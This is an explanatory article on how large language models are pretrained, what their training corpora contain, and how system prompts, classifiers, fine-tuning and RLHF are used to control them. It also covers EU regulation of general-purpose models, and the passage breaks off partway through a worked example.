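# Fine-Tuning and Inference-Time Control for the Safe Deployment of Large Language Models

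## What pretraining produces and what developers add afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train in two phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the network learns to predict text from a huge collection drawn mostly from the web, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A company that offers the model to the public usually adds inference-time controls, such as standing instructions and filters on inputs and outputs, which act while the model is in use and do not change its parameters, or weights.

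Most developers think a base model is unfit for public use without these additions. Whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient are separate questions, and both depend on what pretraining produces.

### How a model learns to predict text

Software first splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other symbols (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023, *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*). For example, the word "jumps" might become two tokens, "jump" and "s" (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*). A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens; Patel uses 32,000.

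Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this step with the opening words "So long and thanks for". Suppose the vocabulary held only three of the book's candidate continuations, "all", "the" and "your", with scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46 and 1.11, which add up to about 6.9, so the probabilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it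 to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

Training needs a measure of error, and the corpus supplies one for free, since the true next token is already on the page. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Over a passage of *T* tokens the average is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

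where θ stands for the weights and $w_t$ for the token at position *t*. In the three-word example, the loss is 0.73 if the passage goes on with "all" and 1.83 if it goes on with "your". A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would incur a loss of 10.37 at every position. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

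Models learn a surprising amount from predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a bit of arithmetic helps a model complete "The square root of 4 is", and some knowledge of literature helps it name who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But a model trained on enough sentences like "The professor said that he" may also come to associate professors only with male pronouns. The loss treats the fact and the stereotype the same way because it measures only how well the model predicted the next token, not whether the sentence was true or safe to act on.

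### What goes into the corpus

Outsiders know little about the text used to train most leading models, and Ji and colleagues note that even the developers lack a full view of these collections, which often run to hundreds of terabytes. Olmo 3, a family of models whose development was led by the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers published the data along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) break down the pretraining mix as follows.

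| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a bigger corpus, with 20.7 trillion tokens from web crawls, code, PDFs and synthetic text.

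Developers discard most of what they collect. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and used simple rules to remove blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. These rules cut 84.6% of the documents. Removing duplicates then reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Duplicates make up much of the crawled web generally. *CuraWeb* (2026) reduced 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion by deleting exact duplicates alone.

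A small model called a quality classifier then scores the remaining text. It is trained to tell chosen examples of good text from ordinary web text. For Olmo 3, the team took the good examples from collections of instructions, explanations and chat transcripts, and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the final mix.

All this work aims at a model that learns more from each token. Filtering for safety has a different aim, which is to keep harmful material out, and Jurafsky and Martin treat the two separately. So does *AICC* (2025), whose pipeline has one step of quality rules and another of blocklists for addresses and keywords. In practice they overlap somewhat. The Olmo team's blocklist catches adult sites, and the JoyAI developers score each document for safety alongside factual accuracy and grammar. But a clear, accurate and well-organised guide to making a poison is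 good text by most of the standards that a quality classifier applies, while a misspelt forum post about gardening is not. A developer's statement that it filtered its corpus carefully therefore tells a reader little about how much dangerous material is still there. (Some researchers want to filter much harder for safety at this stage, which is the main rival to adding controls later.)

### What a base model does with a question

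GPT-3, the model that OpenAI offered to paying customers before ChatGPT, could continue a prompt instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this partly to the training objective, because predicting the next word of internet text is a different task from safely doing what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

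This is a reasonable prediction, because a sentence like that could easily come from a list of exercises, and an item in a list is most likely to be followed by another item. Patel makes the same point about questions, which a base model may follow with more questions because its training text contains lists of them. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four things base models tend to do with a query: repeat it, add further questions, supply background to it, or answer it in a form that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

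Base models seem able to answer at least some questions when the prompt sets up an answer. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and then adds "A:", Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles" to be a very likely next token, and "Darwin" after it. Lin and colleagues found that an untuned Llama 2, a model from Meta, could fluently answer a question about dogs once the reply already began with "Thank you for asking! The". *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) says tuned versions were released because base models have not learned basic skills such as answering questions, which seems too strong.

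The model therefore had the knowledge but lacked the tendency to use it when asked a plain question. Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given some input, from its disposition, which is what it tends to do when someone simply asks. OpenAI described its tuning of GPT-3 as a way to "unlock" abilities the model already had, reasoning that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), citing experiments by Yue and colleagues, similarly holds that common post-training methods mainly raise the chance of a useful output on the first try and do little to extend a model's reasoning.

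The division between pretraining and post-training is less clear than this suggests. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every stage of post-training for their reasoning model, but higher test scores do not by themselves show whether a model acquired an ability or became more likely to use one it already had. After the main pretraining run, the Olmo team also trained its base model on 100 billion tokens of selected text, in a shorter stage it calls midtraining. About 6 billion of those tokens were instructions paired with responses, and about 14 billion more were synthetic questions and answers. A base model from 2025 has thus already trained on many answered questions, and GPT-3's list of requests is probably an extreme case by current standards.

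The distinction between capability and disposition also applies to harmful abilities. If a base model can produce working malicious code, a tuned version that declines to has a different disposition but may be just as capable of producing it.

### One request through a deployed system

After pretraining, developers first post-train the model. They typically continue next-token prediction on example conversations, then train the model to give answers that people or automatic checks prefer. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the pretraining stages. After post-training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

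Suppose a user of a commercial service now types "What is the capital of France?" The service silently adds a system prompt, text in which the company sets the model's role and tone, before the question. These prompts can be long. Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words, including a sentence about not providing information for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The network processes the company's instructions and the user's question as a single text. The system prompt changes the context on which the network bases its predictions but leaves its weights unchanged.

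An input classifier checks the request. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when a user asks for something in a guarded area or when the main model produces a harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, and cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message. The question about France passes the check. A request to build malware would normally go to a less capable model, with a notice to the user.

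The text next reaches the tuned model, which computes its logits. Because of post-training, the beginning of an answer now scores higher than another geography question, and for some requests a refusal scores highest. Post-training is the only safeguard in the chain that is stored in the main model's own weights.

In the next step, decoding, a program converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. Some control methods alter the scores before the program selects a token. The loop runs until the model generates a token that marks the end of the answer.

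Finally, an output classifier examines the answer. Ji and colleagues describe filters that check a finished response before the user sees any of it. Anthropic's safeguards can also stop an answer midway, in which case Anthropic charges for the tokens the user received before the block.

Pretraining and post-training set the main model's weights, and the system prompt, classifiers and decoding program work without changing them. Classifiers have their own weights, which a company can retrain separately. For example, Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026, midway through the Fable models' commercial life. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the Astra model, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline misuse detection.

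Because so much happens outside the weights, one model can become several products. Anthropic (2026) presents Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise notes that its published cybersecurity scores for Astra reflect a special access programme, not the default public configuration. Such scores are evidence of the model's capability, but they don't measure what an ordinary customer can get the service to do.

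### Open and closed weights

This sequence assumes that the company runs the model, as it does when the model is closed. Customers send text through a chat page or programming interface and get text back, but they never receive the weights. The company decides which checks apply, and customers cannot remove them, though some may find ways around them.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model assembles the system around it. The weights include no input or output classifiers, and no system prompt that the user cannot replace. The original developer may publish recommended versions of these, but the user can leave them out. The weights retain the capabilities and dispositions the model learned in training, and the user can train it further. Ji and colleagues conclude that this is why safeguards are unevenly spread across models and products.

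Some releases include more than the tuned model. The Olmo team published its base models alongside the tuned ones, so a user who wants a model without the tuning does not have to undo it. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of similar size, without a base version. Olmo 3 is also "fully open", meaning that its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public. This helps researchers trace a behaviour to its origin, but it gives the developer no more control over what users do with the model.

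An open-weight model can still run behind good safeguards. A hospital that hosts one on its own servers can write a system prompt and install classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. But the hospital decides whether to do this, and the developer has no technical means of imposing the same precautions on others who download the model.

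## The argument for control after pretraining

GPT-3's reply about the moon landing was useless, but it did no harm. The case for surrounding a model with safety tuning, filters and other controls needs more than that, and it rests on five premises:

1. A model trained on web text reproduces the harmful part of that text.
2. Predicting text is a different goal from helping a user, even when the text is clean.
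3. A capable model knows things that people can misuse.
4. Nobody can clean the corpus well enough at an acceptable cost.
5. Measures taken after pretraining can change the model's behaviour enough.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that control after pretraining is necessary, and premise 5 supports the claim that it is sufficient. The gap between predicting and helping shows only that a base model needs more training to be useful, which doesn't justify refusals or classifiers. The safety argument rests on harmful text and dangerous knowledge, and it assumes that developers can't remove either before pretraining. If premises 1 to 4 are true but later measures don't work well enough, the argument implies that the developer should not release the model, even with the best controls it has.

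### What untuned models generate

The best-known evidence that models reproduce harmful text comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020), which tested five models on about 100,000 sentence openings. The researchers scored text with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

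| Model | Training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, other web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web setting | Mixed | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | Mixed | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The model trained on books did worst, which the researchers attributed to the books' high toxicity, so the problem is not limited to web text.

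These numbers do not mean that half of GPT-3's outputs were toxic. If every continuation of every prompt carried the same risk *p*, GPT-2's score of 0.48 would imply

$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.48, \quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.026$$

or about one toxic continuation in forty. Some prompts are much riskier than others, which pushes the true average above 2.6%, but the published score does not say how far above.

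The prompts were also not typical of what people type. Toxic sentences are rare online, and the researchers deliberately collected more of them. Half of their sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the harmless first half of a toxic sentence. A good language model should be expected to continue some of those with toxic text. Among the prompts that led all five models to produce extremely toxic output, the innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". The results are decent evidence that the models had learned the harmful part of the corpus, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary user would have encountered.

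The scorer adds some error too. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80%. They also warn that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man".

### Was there a Wikipedia-only model?

The last row of the table is the most striking. Gehman and colleagues describe its model, CTRL-Wiki, as trained only on Wikipedia, and they were surprised that it still scored 0.44. If training on an encyclopedia alone produced this result, cleaning the corpus would look nearly hopeless.

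CTRL-Wiki was trained on much more than Wikipedia. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) trained a single network on 140 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 Reddit communities and OpenWebText, which also supplied the toxicity prompts. Each training sequence began with a control code that named its source, so that a user could later request a style by putting its code first. CTRL-Wiki is this network with the Wikipedia code in front, so its score tells us almost nothing about the effect of clean training data. The score does show that requesting an encyclopedic style did little to reduce toxicity when the prompt encouraged it, although with no prompt the Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models.

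Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test a year later in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. Perspective rates 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic, against 4.3% for the corpus behind GPT-2. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.16, against 0.33 for GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, it was 0.44 against 0.48. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two models differ in size and design as well as data. But it suggests that cutting the share of toxic documents to a seventh does little to reduce toxicity once the model has a prompt to continue. One possible reason is that language models can amplify the toxicity of their training text, as they did in experiments reported in *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022).

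### Newer untuned models

Models have changed a lot since 2020, and newer tests use different prompts and measures. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families on 10,376 openings from web pages. Each model wrote one 200-token continuation per opening. Overall, 26.7% of the outputs were toxic. The rate was 76% after a toxic opening and 9.6% after a safe one.

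The openings were again a stress test, because the researchers cut each passage at the point most likely to lead to harmful text. They also counted much more than abuse as "toxic", including misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and help with crime. One output counted as toxic alleged that microwave manufacturers had no interest in studying the effects on food and health. The 26.7% and GPT-3's 0.50 are not comparable, so they do not show that toxicity has fallen by half.

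*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) comes closer to the original test, since it also used Perspective with separate toxic and non-toxic prompts. Untuned Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had a "toxicity probability" of 20% to 22% on non-toxic prompts and 98% to 99.5% on toxic ones. The paper presents this measure as an average toxicity score, but Llama's 98.75% on toxic prompts is higher than its expected *maximum* score of 0.84. The figure is more likely the share of prompts that drew a toxic output, which nobody can compare with the 2020 results without knowing how many outputs each prompt got.

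*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses only the 1,199 prompts in the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, on the ground that untreated models already score low for toxicity on the rest. The study draws three continuations per prompt at a setting that makes output nearly deterministic, so low scores are less surprising than they would be with 25 varied continuations.

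Premise 1 therefore still holds for current base models, at least in the sense that they usually continue abusive text abusively and occasionally produce abuse from a harmless prompt. How often they produce abuse with ordinary users is unknown, partly because so few ordinary users ever use a base model.

### Clean text and useful knowledge

CTRL illustrates premise 2 better than premise 1. Given the words "A knife" and the code for horror stories, it wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. With the code for product reviews instead, it wrote a four-star review by someone who had bought knives for her husband. Both are sensible predictions of text from their domain and could come from a perfectly clean corpus, but neither is much use to someone who wants to know how to sharpen a knife.

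The same gap appears with plain facts. Keskar and colleagues point out that a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. A program that samples from this distribution will sometimes pick a wrong city. To make CTRL answer questions reliably enough to be useful, its developers added question-and-answer data and a special code to trigger question answering.

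Premise 2 shows that removing every offensive page from the training data would not produce an assistant, but the argument does not show that the gap between predicting and helping must be closed after pretraining. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, to close the gap at that stage. Developers can also include question-and-answer text in pretraining, as happened in Olmo 3's midtraining, and the more they include, the smaller the gap becomes.

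Premise 3 concerns knowledge that may come from legitimate text. A chemistry textbook isn't toxic, and neither is a tutorial on testing a company's network for weaknesses. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) raises the possibility that a model could also assemble something harmful from several innocuous examples. Toxicity scores can't detect this danger, because instructions for making a weapon can be written without offensive language.

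European regulators take the danger seriously. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from a technology-law society, names lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons among the risks that some general-purpose models could carry. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that developers who sign the code must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These lists don't prove that a given model poses the risks, but the extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 suggest that the model is capable in both subjects.

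### How dirty the corpus is

Some audits bear on how hard it would be to remove the harmful material, but they use quite different detectors and so measure different things.

Luccioni and Viviano sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's release for late 2020, about 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They ran three hate speech detectors: a neural network trained on social media posts, an older statistical classifier, and a word list that flagged any page with at least three matches. They used only a word list to detect sexual content. Mendu and colleagues took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and a newer filtered corpus, FineWeb, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them according to written guidelines on five kinds of harm.

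| Corpus | Audit | Content | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training corpus | Gehman and colleagues | Toxic language | 4.3% |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Toxic language | 2.1% |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | Hate speech | 4.0%, 5.2% or 6.4%, by detector |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | At least one sexual term | 2.4% |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five harms | 4.1% |
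| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five harms | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five harms | 3.9% |

The shares are small and fairly similar, but this agreement is partly luck, because the three hate speech detectors flagged different pages. Perspective classified 0.6% of C4 as toxic, while GPT-4o, which was used to detect more kinds of harm, classified 2.1% as toxic. In a set of 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, GPT-4o missed 21% of the toxic pages, and 13% of the pages it flagged were not toxic.

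The filters that developers already use have only a limited effect on harmful text. C4 and FineWeb were both keyword-filtered, yet FineWeb is hardly cleaner than raw Common Crawl on this measure. A common quality filter scores each page by how well a model of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia, predicts it, so well-written hate speech can still score well. Luccioni and Viviano found that keeping only the best-scoring third of their sample reduced the share of pages with three or more sexual terms from 1.36% to 0.42%, but the share that the neural detector flagged as hate speech rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.8%.

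Better filters help, but they can still leave many toxic pages in a large corpus. Mendu and colleagues trained a dedicated model, HarmFormer, which caught 81% of the pages in their test set that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. At that rate, a filter would miss more than 7 million toxic pages in a corpus of a billion pages with the same share of toxic pages as FineWeb.

Filters also remove text that a model needs. The same audit counted "topical" pages, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as news reports of riots, advice on sexual health, and studies of conspiracy theories. These make up 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb, so a filter that removed pages by subject alone would discard about three useful pages for each toxic one. A model trained without such pages would be worse at helping a worried parent or a public health worker. When Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 more strictly,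 toxicity fell considerably, to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, but only 22% of the documents remained.

The strength of premise 4 depends on what a developer is trying to remove. The premise looks strong for rude or hateful language, which is spread thinly across the web and hard to separate from discussion of it. It is less obviously true for narrow technical knowledge, such as how to culture a particular pathogen, which might appear in only a small number of identifiable documents. The audits here did not measure whether it does.

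### An early dissent

Premise 4 also assumes that the developer starts with a huge crawl and then tries to clean it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) objected to this approach in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wanted developers to curate a corpus by "deciding what to put in" instead. They recommended budgeting for curation and documentation at the start of a project, and creating datasets only as large as people can document (quoted on the CUNY Graduate Center's *Training Data* page).

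Besides containing offensive words, the web overrepresents some people, and each step of collection and filtering makes this worse. GPT-2's corpus came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. GPT-3's developers then filtered Common Crawl for pages that resembled that corpus, Wikipedia, or books. C4's developers removed every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues note that a list that includes "twink" will suppress websites that LGBTQ people built for themselves, and the text there that describes these identities positively.

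The paper's criticism of repair after the fact concerns datasets, though people sometimes read it as an attack on tuning. The paper allows that fine-tuning might help models keep up with changing social views, provided that someone carefully chooses the data for that too. It therefore disputes premise 4 and leaves premise 5 more or less open.

The industry instead trained on corpora too large to document properly. Even Olmo 3's published corpus is far too big for any group of people to read. A corpus small enough to document properly would probably have produced a much weaker model in 2021, and developers competing on capability had little reason to accept that. Whether such a loss of capability is acceptable, though, is for the developer, its customers or a regulator to decide. Luccioni and Viviano suggest that for some applications, a model built for one task from curated examples might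 behave more reliably than a large general one.

### Whether later measures do enough

There is good evidence that post-training changes behaviour. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same measure before and after, tuning cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 20.3% to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B.

On toxic prompts the improvement was much smaller, from 98.8% to 62.8% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79.3% for Mistral. In another stress test, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, and 34% to 40% of the answers were toxic. Gehman and colleagues had earlier compared several remedies on GPT-2 and concluded that none was failsafe. People who try to defeat a model's safeguards also often succeed.

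Whether this is "enough" depends on the harm. A company can tolerate a chatbot that is rude to one user in a thousand. It can't accept the same failure rate for instructions that would help someone start an epidemic, because a single success could be catastrophic and people seeking those instructions will try many times. So premise 5 might hold for insults but not for weapons, even with the same model and the same controls.

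All of these tests also used small open-weight models without the classifiers and system prompts of a commercial service. They provide little evidence about how safe a complete service is, and a service can be safer than the model inside it.

### How the argument entered European regulation

The argument now has some legal weight in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the voluntary code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

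The duties in the Act itself are mandatory. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

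The safety chapter applies to few companies. Its lead drafters assumed that the number would be between 5 and 15, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition. Measure 5.1 of the chapter tells signatories to adopt appropriate safety mitigations and gives eight examples:

1. filtering and cleaning the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
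3. changing the model's behaviour, for instance by tuning it to refuse certain requests;
4. staging access, for instance by admitting vetted users first or holding back the weights;
5. giving other parties tools to reduce the risks;
6. techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour;
7. techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as identification and incident monitoring;
8. other emerging methods, such as ways of making a model's reasoning visible.

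The list starts with data filtering, but most of the other items act on a model that already exists. Even the example for data filtering concerns text that might teach the model bad habits, such as reasoning traces that misrepresent how it reached an answer, and does not mention dangerous knowledge. The items on the list are examples, so a signatory could rely mainly on data filtering if that worked. The chapter also encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly harming biomedical uses.

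The chapter requires mitigations to withstand people who try to defeat them, including by retraining the model, and to suit the way the developer releases it, so it does not simply assume premise 5. For an open-weight model, these requirements rule out relying on a filter that users can leave out. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for mitigations failing. Otherwise it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add further measures and assess the risks again.

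Signatories must also describe the limitations of their mitigations to the AI Office. As a rule, they must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. By testing both, evaluators can learn what the model can do and how much of that the mitigations prevent.

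## How fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or scored answers. It is the only common safeguard that changes the main model's weights. The premise that measures taken after pretraining can change behaviour enough therefore depends heavily on fine-tuning. The methods differ mainly in what people must supply, from complete example answers to a list of written rules.

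### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method uses pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *y* for the model to imitate. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. Here the policy is the language model, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training on examples in which an answer follows a question produces a model that does the same.

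*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from its customers and some of their own. The team then trained the model on this data 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its output, which suggests that how well a model predicts good answers is an imperfect measure of how well it writes them.

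A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can add examples of such requests, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data. This makes refusals more likely, but the loss doesn't measure how bad other answers are. An answer with a spelling mistake and an answer with instructions for making a poison both count only as departures from the example. Ji and colleagues also point out that good examples may not exist for the behaviour a developer wants to change.

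### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, so the second method starts with comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, the answer a person preferred ($y_w$), and the one they rejected ($y_l$). Developers take a language model, replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train this reward model to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

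The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

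Suppose a reward model scores a safe answer at +1 and a harmful one at −2. The gap is 3, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the safe answer is 95.3%. The loss is 0.05 if the person did prefer the safe answer and 3.05 if they preferred the harmful one, in which case training will push the two scores closer together. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the prediction or the loss.

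For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. In a test that held out some of the contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so their preferences were quite a noisy target and a much more accurate model was hardly possible.

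### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the next stage, the language model is given prompts without answers. It writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. At the time of InstructGPT, the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The whole procedure, from human comparisons to the final model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

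Maximising the score alone would be risky. The reward model has learned from answers that an ordinary language model would write, and its scores for strange text may be badly wrong. A model that chases the score could also end up giving one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge a penalty for moving away from it:

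$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving.

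The penalty does not prevent every side effect. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Raising β, the penalty's weight, did not fully fix this. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning worked better, though InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on a few tests.

### What the penalised objective produces

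The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form, which shows what tuning of this kind can and cannot do. Take a single prompt and leave *x* out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a candidate solution, where *Z* is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

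Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Put this into the first sum of *J*. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*. The tuned probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$.

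The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses as the reference a base model that can give only two answers to a dangerous request. The harmful answer has a probability of 0.10 and a reward of −2, and the safe answer has a probability of 0.90 and a reward of +1.

| | Harmful answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
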